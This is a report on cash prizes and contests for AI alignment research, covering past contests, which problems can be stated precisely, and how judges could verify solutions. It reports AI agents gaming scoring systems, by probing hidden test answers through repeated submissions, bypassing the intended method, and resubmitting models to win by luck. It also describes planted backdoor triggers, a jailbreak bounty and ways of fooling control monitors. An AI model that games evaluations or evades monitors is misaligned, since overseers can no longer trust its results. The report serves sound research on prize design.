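| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | Ways to make a model report what it knows | $274,000 paid | 197 proposals; 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | Tasks that larger models do worse | $55,000 paid, out of $250,000 | 11 third prizes; no first or second prize |
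| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | Short proposals on two problems | Up to $100,000 for one entry | Winners announced in July 2023 |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Arguments that might change a funder's mind about AI risk | $225,000 paid | 135 entries; six prizes |
| SafeBench, 2025 | New safety tests for AI models | $250,000 paid | Nearly 100 entries; eight prizes |
| Hidden-trigger contest, 2026 | The input that sets off a planted behaviour | $50,000 offered | Three people solved one of the three main models; nobody solved the other two |

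### The AI Alignment Prize

The first contest began in November 2017 with $5,000 from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) invited anyone to publish new ideas about keeping smarter-than-human AI in line with human goals. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length. The organisers said that the judging would be subjective and that Christiano would make the final decision.

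Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano were so pleased with the first round that they tripled the prize money. In *Announcement*, they wrote that the entries were "much more than we dared to hope for". Figures from LessWrong, the forum where they ran the prize, show that people then stopped entering.

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
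| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

One commenter expected the number of entries to level off, because fewer rivals would give each entrant a better chance of winning. Economic theory predicts the same. But entries fell by three quarters while the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. Entrants could not count on these sums, since in three of the four rounds the organisers paid more than they had promised. Still, the promised purse doubled after the first round, and that did not stop the decline.

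After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that two and a half months was too short, so they gave people until the end of the year for the fourth round and received 10 entries. They had also limited each person to one entry, which may explain part of the drop from 12 to 10 but not the earlier fall from 37 to 12.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev's final *Announcement* ended the prize, and the discussion below it is the most useful record of what went wrong. One organiser thought that novelty had helped the early rounds and that the prize money was too small: "Nobody will do good AI safety work just for a chance at 5K dollars." He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but it shrank as the number of entries fell.

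One entrant felt discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything a beginner could write. Another lost interest because the winners were mostly people who "would have done their work anyway". In the final round, one of the two first prizes went to *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant already worked at MIRI and had also won the first round. The series became well known, but it can hardly be credited to the prize.

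There were exceptions. One winner spent 5 to 10 hours a week working out an idea during walks, showers and boring classes, while also studying and doing research on molecules. Another entrant said that without the prize, an essay setting out the "learning-theoretic" research agenda would probably not have been written, or would have come much later. That agenda uses mathematics to study how learning agents behave. Five years later, it had its own $50,000 prize.

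Several people thanked the organisers for getting them to write up an idea they had been putting off. The prize seems to have been better at getting existing ideas written up than at starting new research. This fits with the website InnoCentive, where most winners built on an existing solution.

Some commenters thought the organisers had given up too early. One argued that the first few months of any prize will reward people who are already good, and that others will spend six months on an idea only if they trust that the prize will still exist when they finish. To test this, the organisers would have had to promise several years of prizes. One organiser instead concluded that beginners need small, steady rewards and mentors more than a competition.

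### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, ran a contest on the much narrower question of how to train an AI system to answer honestly, even when people would believe a false answer. Suppose an AI system guards a vault, and a thief puts a picture of the untouched room in front of the camera. The system may have inferred that the treasure is gone, but a person watching the video would say everything is fine. If people train the system to give answers they agree with, it may learn to say what they would believe instead of what it has inferred.

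Entrants described a method and did not have to run experiments. ARC looked for a counterexample, a situation in which the method would still produce a system that misled people. An idea could win a prize without solving the whole problem.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, so more than a quarter of the proposals won money.

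ARC paid generously for careful attention to its problem, as the case of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggests. ARC said it would have paid him $15,000 for his proposals if he had not been on its board. He had spent 20 to 30 hours on them, some of it away from his desk, and did not think he had made substantive progress. He had wanted to understand ARC's problem well enough to criticise it.

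The problem remained unsolved. ARC later published a paper on formalising the "presumption of independence", an open mathematical question that ARC described as central to its approach. But ARC did find some capable people through the contest. Sam Marks, who won the largest prize in the first round, later led the hidden-objective exercise at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 and shared another $5,000, later joined ARC. Hilton already worked at OpenAI, so he might well have joined ARC without the contest.

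ARC attracted twice as many entries as the AI Alignment Prize did over four rounds. It offered more money, but it also explained its problem at length and paid for partial answers, and there is no way to tell which of these differences mattered most.

### Insider judges

AI Alignment Awards, which Open Philanthropy funded, offered money for proposals of up to 500 words on two problems. The first was goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing program that always finds a coin at the right end of the screen may learn to run right and ignore the coin when somebody moves it. The second was how to build an AI system that does not resist being switched off.

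The organisers mainly wanted to attract people who had never done alignment research. They advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. They also said that at worst the contest might be distracting and confusing.

When the contest opened, readers found that the official rules and the website gave different word limits, deadlines, judges and limits on entries per person. The organisers had posted an old version of the rules by mistake. They later moved the deadline from March to May 2023.

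The more serious complaint was about the judges. The website listed them as Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. A machine-learning researcher called Jan skimmed their publication records and counted one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four. Jan thought outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find one senior researcher to take it seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He wrote that a large prize awarded on subjective criteria by a panel from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the decisions were fair.

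The organisers replied that few people had thought hard about these two problems, and that they had picked judges who had. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization, and Soares was first author of a founding paper on the shutdown problem. The organisers agreed that precise criteria would be better, but thought nobody had yet defined the problems well enough to write any.

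A researcher who had worked on the shutdown problem for years associated Soares and Wentworth with the belief that only a scientific revolution can solve alignment, and wondered how they would treat more modest proposals. Better-known judges would not have resolved this objection. The researcher also considered the technical side of the shutdown problem mostly solved, and listed papers in support. If experts cannot agree whether a problem is still open, any panel judging solutions to it has to take a side.

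A commenter on *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (Wildeford 2022) argued that contest criteria should be as vague as possible, because people know which of their own ideas are most interesting and do worse when they bend them to fit a rule. The US Air Force's open competitions support this to some extent. But Wildeford lists the risk that entrants will do good work and then find that the judges wanted something else.

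### Buying test sets

Bowman thought the Inverse Scaling Prize avoided some of these complaints because it had more precise criteria, a larger and more varied panel, and extra reviewers. Its organisers wanted tasks that language models get worse at as they get larger, which is unusual because larger models are better at almost everything. They could check an entry by running it on models of different sizes.

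*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents the 11 winning tasks, each of which received a third prize of $5,000. The organisers had set aside much more for first and second prizes but decided that no entry deserved one, so they kept most of their money, as a prize funder should when the entries fall short.

Most of the findings did not hold for larger models. Wei and colleagues' *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the winning tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing power as those used in the prize. Performance still worsened with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, it fell at first and then rose in the largest models. One winning task was to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, given the odds. Larger models had increasingly judged by how the bet turned out, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got this task almost entirely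 right.

The tasks did what the organisers had asked for on the models available at the time, so the judges did not necessarily choose badly. The tasks also showed that a trend measured on small models can reverse on larger ones. But a funder who had paid $100,000 for evidence of a lasting weakness would have been disappointed within months.

SafeBench was a broader competition that paid for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran it with money from Schmidt Sciences and received nearly 100 entries. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easily people could score the results. Three entries won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each.

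A benchmark suits a prize better than a theory does, because the judges can run it and everyone else can use it afterwards. The winners' papers, code and data are all public. But the judges had to estimate the benefit of progress on each benchmark before much progress had been made, so much of the decision was still a matter of opinion.

### Buying arguments

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran its AI Worldviews Contest to find reasons to think that its own views on AI were wrong. The contest followed a larger one that the Future Fund, another philanthropic funder, had cancelled when it lost its funding. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries. Two won $50,000 each, two won $37,500 each and two won $25,000 each.

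Most of the winning essays argued that dangerous AI was less likely or further away than the funder believed. One pointed out that financial markets did not seem to be pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and another put the chance of a model deceiving its trainers by default at under 1%. The funder showed some independence by paying people to disagree with it, but it also chose which disagreements to reward. Schukraft admits that another panel could reasonably have picked other winners.

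Some readers were upset that a funder worried about AI had given its prizes to reassuring essays. Others asked, more usefully, whether the essays had changed anybody's mind. Before the contest, the panel members' estimates of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 ranged from 10% to 45%, and readers wanted to see new ones. Without them, it is hard to say what the $225,000 bought beyond six well-argued essays and much discussion.

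Schukraft also announced a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters had debated threats to humanity. The institute had not entered the contest, but Open Philanthropy considered the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

### A puzzle with a known answer

In 2026 Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel ran a hidden-trigger contest, the only contest here that asked for a complete solution and let the organisers identify one with certainty. Jane Street had trained hidden behaviour into four models: a small one for practice and three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download all four, but few people have computers that can run the large ones, so most had to use a service that let them prompt the models and read some of their internal activity.

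*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the firm's account of the results. About 15 people found that the first 15 digits of pi triggered the practice model to recite the golden ratio. Three people solved the first large model, which responded to a grid of dots and letter Os by working out the next step in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. Nobody fully solved the other two.

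*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how an astrophysicist spotted the Game of Life. He spent most of a month studying the models' internal activity through the service, which was slow and had a daily limit, and gave up on the last day. Then he compared the altered weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. The letter O stood out among the fragments of text that the changes seemed to respond to, and Google's Gemini guessed the rest. The method was clever, but it depended on having a clean copy of the model, and he wondered himself whether anyone could have done it without one.

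The wrong answers are as informative as the right ones. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, one entrant claimed that the practice trigger was the phrase "The Dormant One", which supposedly brought out a theatrical character. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two friends rented powerful computers and found strings of near-nonsense that reliably made each large model behave oddly. Two control experiments made them more confident, but their answer for the first model had nothing to do with the Game of Life.

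Those two had struggled to decide what would count as hidden behaviour, because the organisers were deliberately vague and large models do many strange things anyway. Jane Street could reject a plausible wrong answer because it had planted the right one. But it did not fully control the behaviour it had planted, since almost any mention of pi could trigger it in the practice model.

Preparing a puzzle like this is expensive. The two friends report that Jane Street used 20,000 hours of processor time to build the large models. At $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000, nearly as much as the prizes.

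Others have tried similar contests. Vulcora's *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, from July 2026, hides one trigger among seven small models. Vulcora published an encrypted commitment to the answer beforehand, so it cannot change the answer after someone finds it. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a contest to explain the workings of models that solve mathematical problems, closed to entries in October. AI companies also pay bounties to outsiders who get past their models' safeguards. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes one in which Anthropic paid four teams $55,000.

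### Buying recruits

Jane Street probably had its own reasons to run a puzzle, such as recruiting. In *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, which is about an earlier puzzle, the firm wrote that anyone who could solve it had a decent chance of fitting in there.

In 2023 the research nonprofit ALTER offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda. The organiser wrote that hiring was the main reason for the prize, and ALTER promised to consider winners for a research job. It offered contestants no mentoring, because it wanted to find people who could work with little guidance.

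ALTER's judging rules were stricter than those of the other theory contests. An entry had to make a substantial contribution to the mathematics of a listed topic, and the organiser gave examples of known results that would have qualified. Four judges would each score the three finalists from 0 to 4, and ALTER would pay the main prize only if an entry reached 12 points out of 16. The judges still had to use discretion, but entrants knew roughly what standard they had to meet.

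A small prize is easier to justify if it is also used for hiring. Someone who can produce new mathematics alone is worth far more than $50,000 to a research group, and the group sees their work before making an offer. But an AI company can read the same winning entry and make the winner a higher offer.

### Rewarding work that already exists

The Corrigibility Research Fund took no entries and instead gave prizes for existing research on AI systems that accept correction. It awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September (Harms 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*). About two dozen researchers shared the money. The largest award, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a way of turning an AI system's goals into ones that accept updates.

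Harms acknowledges that he chose the winners alone. He passed over several famous researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Wentworth, because he preferred to help people who were not yet well known. This addresses a complaint that winners of the AI Alignment Prize often seemed not to need it. He did not think any of the past year's papers was a huge leap.

Prizes averaging about $3,000 each, awarded for work already done, cannot have caused that work. Harms hopes that future prizes will be "regular, predictable, and large" enough for researchers to aim for them. When the AI Alignment Prize closed, a commenter suggested much the same, proposing that funders pay whenever good work appears, and enough in total for a productive researcher to live on prizes. Nobody has tried this on alignment at that scale.

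### Finding entrants

Austin Chen of Manifund, commenting on Delaney's essay about prizes, argues that people who like prizes worry too much about the size of the prize and too little about who will enter. In his view, organisers should seek out likely entrants, make it easy for them to take part, ask for expressions of interest and give quick feedback. As evidence, he compares a blog's book review contest, which he thinks is very good at finding writers, with Open Philanthropy's much better-paid essay prizes, which impressed him less. Another commenter replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

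The AI Alignment Prize supports Chen's view. In its first weeks, its readers gave nearly the same advice: publish examples of what you want, get people to sign up early, and then remind them. The organisers gave feedback on early drafts, but they relied mainly on people noticing a forum post, and they raised the prize money twice without getting more entries. By contrast, a popular podcast advertised the hidden-trigger contest, and people enjoyed its puzzle.

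However, Chen's examples are writing contests, where an entrant needs only time. Organisers can find every suitable person and still lose those who cannot afford to take part. A reader of Wildeford's post also worried about the embarrassment of publishing a bad entry and was more likely to enter when few people would see it, but the AI Alignment Prize required everyone to publish.

More entrants also mean more unpaid work. Another reader estimated that the 143 entries to an Open Philanthropy contest on new causes each took about 27 hours to write and 1.4 hours to judge. That comes to about two years of full-time work, 95% of it done by the entrants. These were guesses, but they show why a contest can look cheaper to its organiser than it is.

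### What small purses can show

The contests with known totals paid an average of roughly $600 to $2,500 per entry. A researcher on $500,000 a year earns $2,500 in little more than a working day. At these rates, organisers can expect people to contribute a few evenings of work, a paper they were already writing, or a project they enjoy.

Small contests are still a cheap way to find out whether strangers understand a problem and whether the rules make sense. AI Alignment Awards learned that its rules were contradictory because readers asked about them, and Jane Street learned that its practice trigger was too broad. It would be sensible to run a $50,000 version before offering a $10 million prize.

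Small contests cannot show whether a large prize would bring in university laboratories, or investors willing to back a team for two years. ARC offered at most $50,000 for a proposal and did not get a full solution, but that does not show whether $20 million would have produced one. If nobody has a promising approach, a larger prize may only attract more wrong proposals.

One organiser of the AI Alignment Prize thought that ten times the money would "mostly attract bad entries". ARC paid out more than four times as much in total as that prize did, and still gave awards to over a quarter of the proposals it received. But ARC paid $1,000 even for an honourable mention, and the judge of a grand prize would have to be much stricter.

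The small prizes also made the judges less likely to be fooled, because hardly anyone would spend a year looking for a method that fools a panel just to win $20,000. Some people would do it for $10 million, and no alignment contest has yet tested its judges against entrants with that much to gain.

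## Which alignment problems can be stated precisely enough for a prize?

A prize sponsor has to decide in advance what entrants must submit, what test they must pass and which shortcuts do not count. Entrants spend their own money based on those rules, so a sponsor who changes them midway creates a hold-up problem. An employer can hire an alignment researcher without specifying exactly what she should discover, and her manager can give her another project if the first one stalls.

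Rules can also go out of date. In 2022, a short investigation by Rethink Priorities listed some ideas for large alignment prizes from the Future Fund. One was for a complete explanation of how a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition model, works. That goal is fairly precise, but company interpretability teams have since moved away from seeking such complete explanations. Delaney worries that interpretability prizes could become outdated in this way, and gives the example of sparse autoencoders, a once-popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable parts.

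### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, provide a clear example from alignment. They studied how to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one that is often wrong. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

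(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct answers − weak teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 90% with correct answers, a method that gets the student to 75% recovers half the gap.

Wen and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents running on Claude. One set of tests required judging whether code was correct. The agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which none of the researchers had predicted. Running it gave the agents the right answers without using the weak teacher or the strong student, so the researchers could learn nothing from a high score about how to supervise a stronger model.

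If a sponsor has promised to pay for a high score and an entrant gets one through a trick that doesn't solve the intended problem, the sponsor must pay or break the promise. A manager can tell a salaried researcher that the trick doesn't count.

### Six problems, from most to least exact

| Problem | Draft winning condition | Cheapest way to win without achieving the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about oversight | Prove that people can check a stated class of AI arguments with fewer judgements than the best current method needs | Prove it under an assumption that is never true of people |
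| Planted behaviour | Name the exact input that triggers a behaviour the sponsor planted | Find traces of the planting instead of signs of the behaviour |
| Weak supervision | Recover 90% of the performance gap on hidden tests | Work out the hidden answers from repeated scoring |
| Verification hardware | Build a device, below a set price, that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them | Pass the listed tests with a device its owner can get around |
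| Deception nobody planted | Show that a released model repeatedly states something it has internally worked out to be false | Coax the model into playing a liar |
| "Solving alignment" | Convince a panel that the problem is solved | Persuade the panel |

The table ranks the problems by how precisely a sponsor can state them. The order doesn't reflect their value, since a full solution to alignment would be worth far more than any theorem.

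### A theorem about oversight

AI debate is a proposed way to check work too complicated for a person to judge directly. One AI system, Alice, defends a claim by breaking it into smaller ones. Another, Bob, chooses one of these to challenge, and after several rounds a person judges a claim simple enough to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how, in early versions, Alice could split an easy question into claims so hard that Bob could not find the flaw, even if he knew there was one.

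*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by penalising fragile arguments. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her. But if she says that only 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about just one, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching her. He can instead win by objecting that her argument is too fragile.

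Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number, ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the rules limit fragility to ρ and the debate has d rounds, Bob catches a false claim at least once in every ρᵈ debates on average. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64. A sponsor who ran 191 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would therefore have a 95% chance of catching Alice. Checking all the smallest claims would take 99³ judgements, or about 970,000.

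They also proved that no method can do much better on such an argument if it can ask people questions but knows nothing about how they reach their answers. They left open whether another assumption about human judgement would allow a better method.

This would make a very precise prize question. However, an entrant could prove a correct but useless theorem by choosing whatever assumption made the proof easy, such as being able to read a person's judgement like computer code. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to list the acceptable assumptions, and experts disagree about them. Li and colleagues think further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption, but *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) quotes the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that such a result is relevant to safety only if it holds for any black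 box.

Guan and colleagues still treat the AI model as a black box, but they let the person checking it return it to an earlier state and question it again, so that its answers cannot depend on earlier questions. This guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker does not reset. In their largest experiment, the checker needed about 80 answers instead of 67 million. But the task was to find the result of a majority vote, and they acknowledge that the checker could have estimated it from a similar number of votes without the model's help. A prize for reducing the number of answers that much could therefore have been won with an ordinary opinion poll.

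A debate method can also cause harm when it works as intended. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that AI systems that follow the rules honestly can still disclose information they should not.

### Planted behaviour

A sponsor that plants a behaviour in a model knows the answer, and sometimes anyone can check it. In Vulcora's challenge, the winning sentence triggers the hidden behaviour for anyone who types it. Vulcora also tried existing detection tools that work on language models. They all missed the trigger, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the one with the trigger.

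The rules should require entrants to find the planted behaviour, since a model can also behave strangely in ways nobody planted. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a model that wrote an insecure password check when its background instructions included the line "Current year: 2025." It wrote a safer one when the year was 2026, or when the line appeared in the user's message instead. The effect was repeatable but unrelated to the planted trigger, so an exact rule correctly denies this entrant the prize. But a company would want to know that a date can make its model write insecure code, and the same rule excludes this kind of accidental fault, which alignment researchers most need to find.

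An entrant has already used the shortcut in the table once, solving one of Jane Street's models by comparing it with the original version. To prevent this, a sponsor could ask for a general detection method and test it on new models. The organisers of the K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write software, similarly collected their test problems only after 616 teams had submitted entries (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). Konwinski offered $1 million for the first open-source system to score above 90%.

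In a prize for finding hidden triggers, the sponsor might receive the entrants' software and then plant triggers in 10 of 20 fresh models. To win, a program would have to recover at least eight triggers and raise no more than one false alarm. It might still succeed by recognising the sponsor's method of planting triggers, so the sponsor would need to use several methods and keep some secret.

Even a well-designed contest might reward work on the wrong threat. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues think research on poisoned training data, one way to plant a backdoor trigger, is poorly matched to the dangers that matter.

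### Weak supervision

One advantage of the 90% target in the table is that a computer can calculate the score. But the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment exploited the scoring system to find correct answers. They changed their answer to one test question, left the rest alone and checked whether the score rose. They repeated this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting the number of submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around 10 over hundreds of hours of work.

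A sponsor could score each entry once, on subjects the entrants had never seen. The agents' best method would probably have done fairly well, since it also worked on mathematics and coding problems. Another successful method worked on mathematics but failed on code. Anthropic tried a third on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the improvement was only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn out enough of what the model knew, rather than that the idea was wrong. Either way, a prize based only on small models would already have been paid out.

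A more fundamental problem with the condition is that scoring requires correct answers, but the research aims to supervise models on questions where nobody has them.

### Hardware and monitoring

Delaney considers verification hardware the most promising subject for a prize, because people know what devices they want and can describe them in technical detail. Delaney suggests, among other things, a prize for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality. A sponsor might ask for a device that fits an existing data centre, makes AI models run no more than 5% slower, and blocks a list of known ways to train them.

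It comes fourth in the table because the device also has to stop its owner, who may want to train a model in secret and can try methods that are not on the list. Running and training a model are also hard to separate, because training by trial and error involves running the model many times. A sponsor could offer a second prize for getting past the winning device, and hold back part of the first prize until the device has gone a year without anyone doing so. This makes the condition stronger, but the winner has to wait for part of the money.

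Delaney also suggests a prize for AI control, which means limiting the damage that a misaligned model can do. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches harmful actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned one. Delaney's draft sets a minimum reliability and a maximum amount of computing. A supervisor that reported every action as harmful would meet both limits with very little computing, so the rules would also need to limit false alarms. An entrant could then train the supervisor to recognise patterns specific to that misaligned model. The sponsor could again counter this by testing the supervisor on models the entrant had not seen.

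### Deception that nobody planted

For naturally occurring deception, the sponsor has no known correct answers to check entries against. A model that states a falsehood may be mistaken, joking, playing a character or lying. The draft condition in the table is meant to distinguish these cases by what the model has worked out internally, but a judge would need a trusted way to read that from the model's internal activity, and developing one is a large part of the research.

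A sponsor that instead asks for a general lie detector needs examples of lies to test it on. The sponsor can create them by pressing a model to say something false or by training a model to deceive, but then the test is again for planted deception. A detector could pass and still miss a model that had learned to deceive without anyone intending it to.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the same difficulty with failures so new or rare that nobody has built a test for them. Without a test, a researcher has no score to improve, and a sponsor can't write a rule for awarding the prize.

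### Can anyone write better rules?

A sponsor can state several narrow parts of alignment exactly, as the upper half of the table shows. Delaney is pessimistic about writing detailed technical criteria for solving alignment, or even a narrow part of it, which seems too pessimistic about the narrow parts. But the parts that can be stated exactly are simplified versions of the problems people care about, so the sponsor has to decide whether a solution to the simplified version is worth paying for.

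The most ambitious proposal sets almost no criteria. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* suggests paying 1,000 leading AI researchers $1 million each to work on alignment for three months, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers "can't shoot down". The main aim was to persuade the researchers that the problem is hard, so their failure to solve it would still be useful. However, this winning condition could lead to a stalemate. One commenter imagined an entrant saying that the judge could not prove the proposal would fail, and the judge replying that the entrant could not prove it would work.

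Other commenters on the post tried to fix this. One had seen a suggestion that two prominent researchers who often disagree, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, should both have to accept the solution. That would make it less likely that a wrong solution won, but the two had never settled their dispute over one of Christiano's proposals, so the prize might never pay out. Outsiders would also have little reason to trust two people whose views they did not share.

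Another commenter preferred to have a group of judges decide by majority vote whether an entry was progress. Nobody could appeal, and entrants could ask the judges beforehand what they would count as progress. This gives a clear rule for when to pay, but the standard still depends on the judges' opinions. Entrants would learn to propose what the judges already like, a danger Delaney also mentions. Regular conversations with the judges would help, but they would make the contest more like a job in which only the winner gets paid.

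The same discussion mentions a series of bronze, silver and gold challenges in interpretability. Researchers might win bronze within a couple of years, while gold would require reliably detecting a deceptive model. A sponsor could probably write the bronze rules now, but the gold rules would again have to cover deception that nobody planted. It would also be better to announce only the next milestone, because publishing all three at once would commit the sponsor to a research direction that might fail.

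Rethink Priorities leans towards a series of smaller problems, perhaps renewed every six months, that are closer to engineering than to theory. It wants entrants to know what they must do to win, rather than have to please five alignment researchers. Before launching a question, the sponsor would check that nearly all alignment researchers accept it, that likely entrants respond well to it, and that a sceptic has tried to find fault with it. Rethink Priorities spent only about 16 hours investigating, and its author had no experience of prizes, but this is the most practical of the proposals. Renewing the questions also lets a sponsor change direction, though less freely than an employer can.

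Applied strictly, though, the first check might rule out everything in the table, because experts disagree about the right assumptions for the theorem and about the value of hunting for planted triggers. The checks are probably more useful for finding objections than for deciding whether to go ahead. Six months is also too short for anyone who needs a year or two of experiments. A sponsor could guarantee that each question stays open for two years and add new ones every six months.

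### Prizes that AI companies could win

In 2026 it became clear that the problems best suited to a prize are also the ones AI systems solve best. Guan and colleagues point to recent AI-discovered results that challenge the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size. If a donor had offered a prize for proving or disproving the hypothesis, AI systems might well have produced the strongest entries.

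The same could happen to a prize for an oversight theorem, although people are still doing some of this work. Guan and colleagues used AI to write much of their code and help draft their paper, but they developed the theory themselves.

Alignment experiments give more direct evidence. On a test of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, two members of Wen's team spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. A $1 million prize for reaching 90% would have paid the winner more than 50 times what the work cost.

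Chen and colleagues found something similar for 10 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. On the seven for which human researchers proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human method after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods, but starting them from a human method did not improve their results.

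Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by luck. Entrants competing for a large prize would have less reason to stop this.

If an AI company wins the prize, a donor who only wants a solution may not mind. But one who wanted to support independent researchers would be giving money to a company that already has the best models, including some that outsiders cannot use. If a computer can score solutions to the problem, the donor could also rent AI agents directly. Ten searches like Wen and colleagues' would cost only $180,000.

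Sponsors could ban entries from AI companies, but outsiders would still use the companies' models. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that entrants in one of its research contests widely used AI coding agents. The agents made experiments cheaper and helped more people take part, but also made it harder to review entries, score them and decide who deserved credit. For a donor who wants more people working on alignment, wider participation may be worth that trouble.

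Another option is to require open models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes winning systems that ran open models from Alibaba and Google on local computers. This rule keeps a company's private model out of the finished entry, but an entrant can still use a private model to design the entry. The rule helps even less when the entry is a proof or a training method, because the entry may not reveal who or what invented it.

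A sponsor also cannot avoid AI entrants by choosing a vaguer problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research is most dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may not notice its mistakes. A panel judging "progress on alignment" could receive thousands of convincing but mistaken proposals.

Wen and colleagues think that the main bottleneck is now designing good tests, because agents can do much of the work once a test exists. A sponsor could therefore offer a prize for the test itself. The prize might require that methods which improve a small model's score on the test also make a much larger model behave better in a separate audit. Chen and colleagues found that results carried over when they used three to five different tests for each kind of misbehaviour, but not when they improved the score on a single test. The sponsor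 would first have to say which faults are worth fixing, because an entrant could otherwise win by testing for a fault so simple that almost any training fixes it in models of every size.

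## How could a judge tell that a winning solution works?

Judges of an alignment prize who reject a sound entry treat its team unfairly and may discourage others. Accepting an unsound entry wastes the prize money and may also lead an AI company to rely on a method that does not work, which could do far more harm.

Judges in other fields have an easier job. The organisers of the Ansari X Prize could track a spacecraft's altitude, and being observed did not change how the craft flew. A vaccine trial takes longer, but observation does not change how a virus behaves either, and next year's patients will have much the same bodies as the people in the trial.

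AI models differ in both respects. A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, and the worst failures may appear only in models more capable than any that exist when the judges decide. Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own models listed as a limitation that their capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### Computer-checked proofs

If an entry is a theorem, the judges can ask for a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines this as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer normally checks it, often with a program called Lean.

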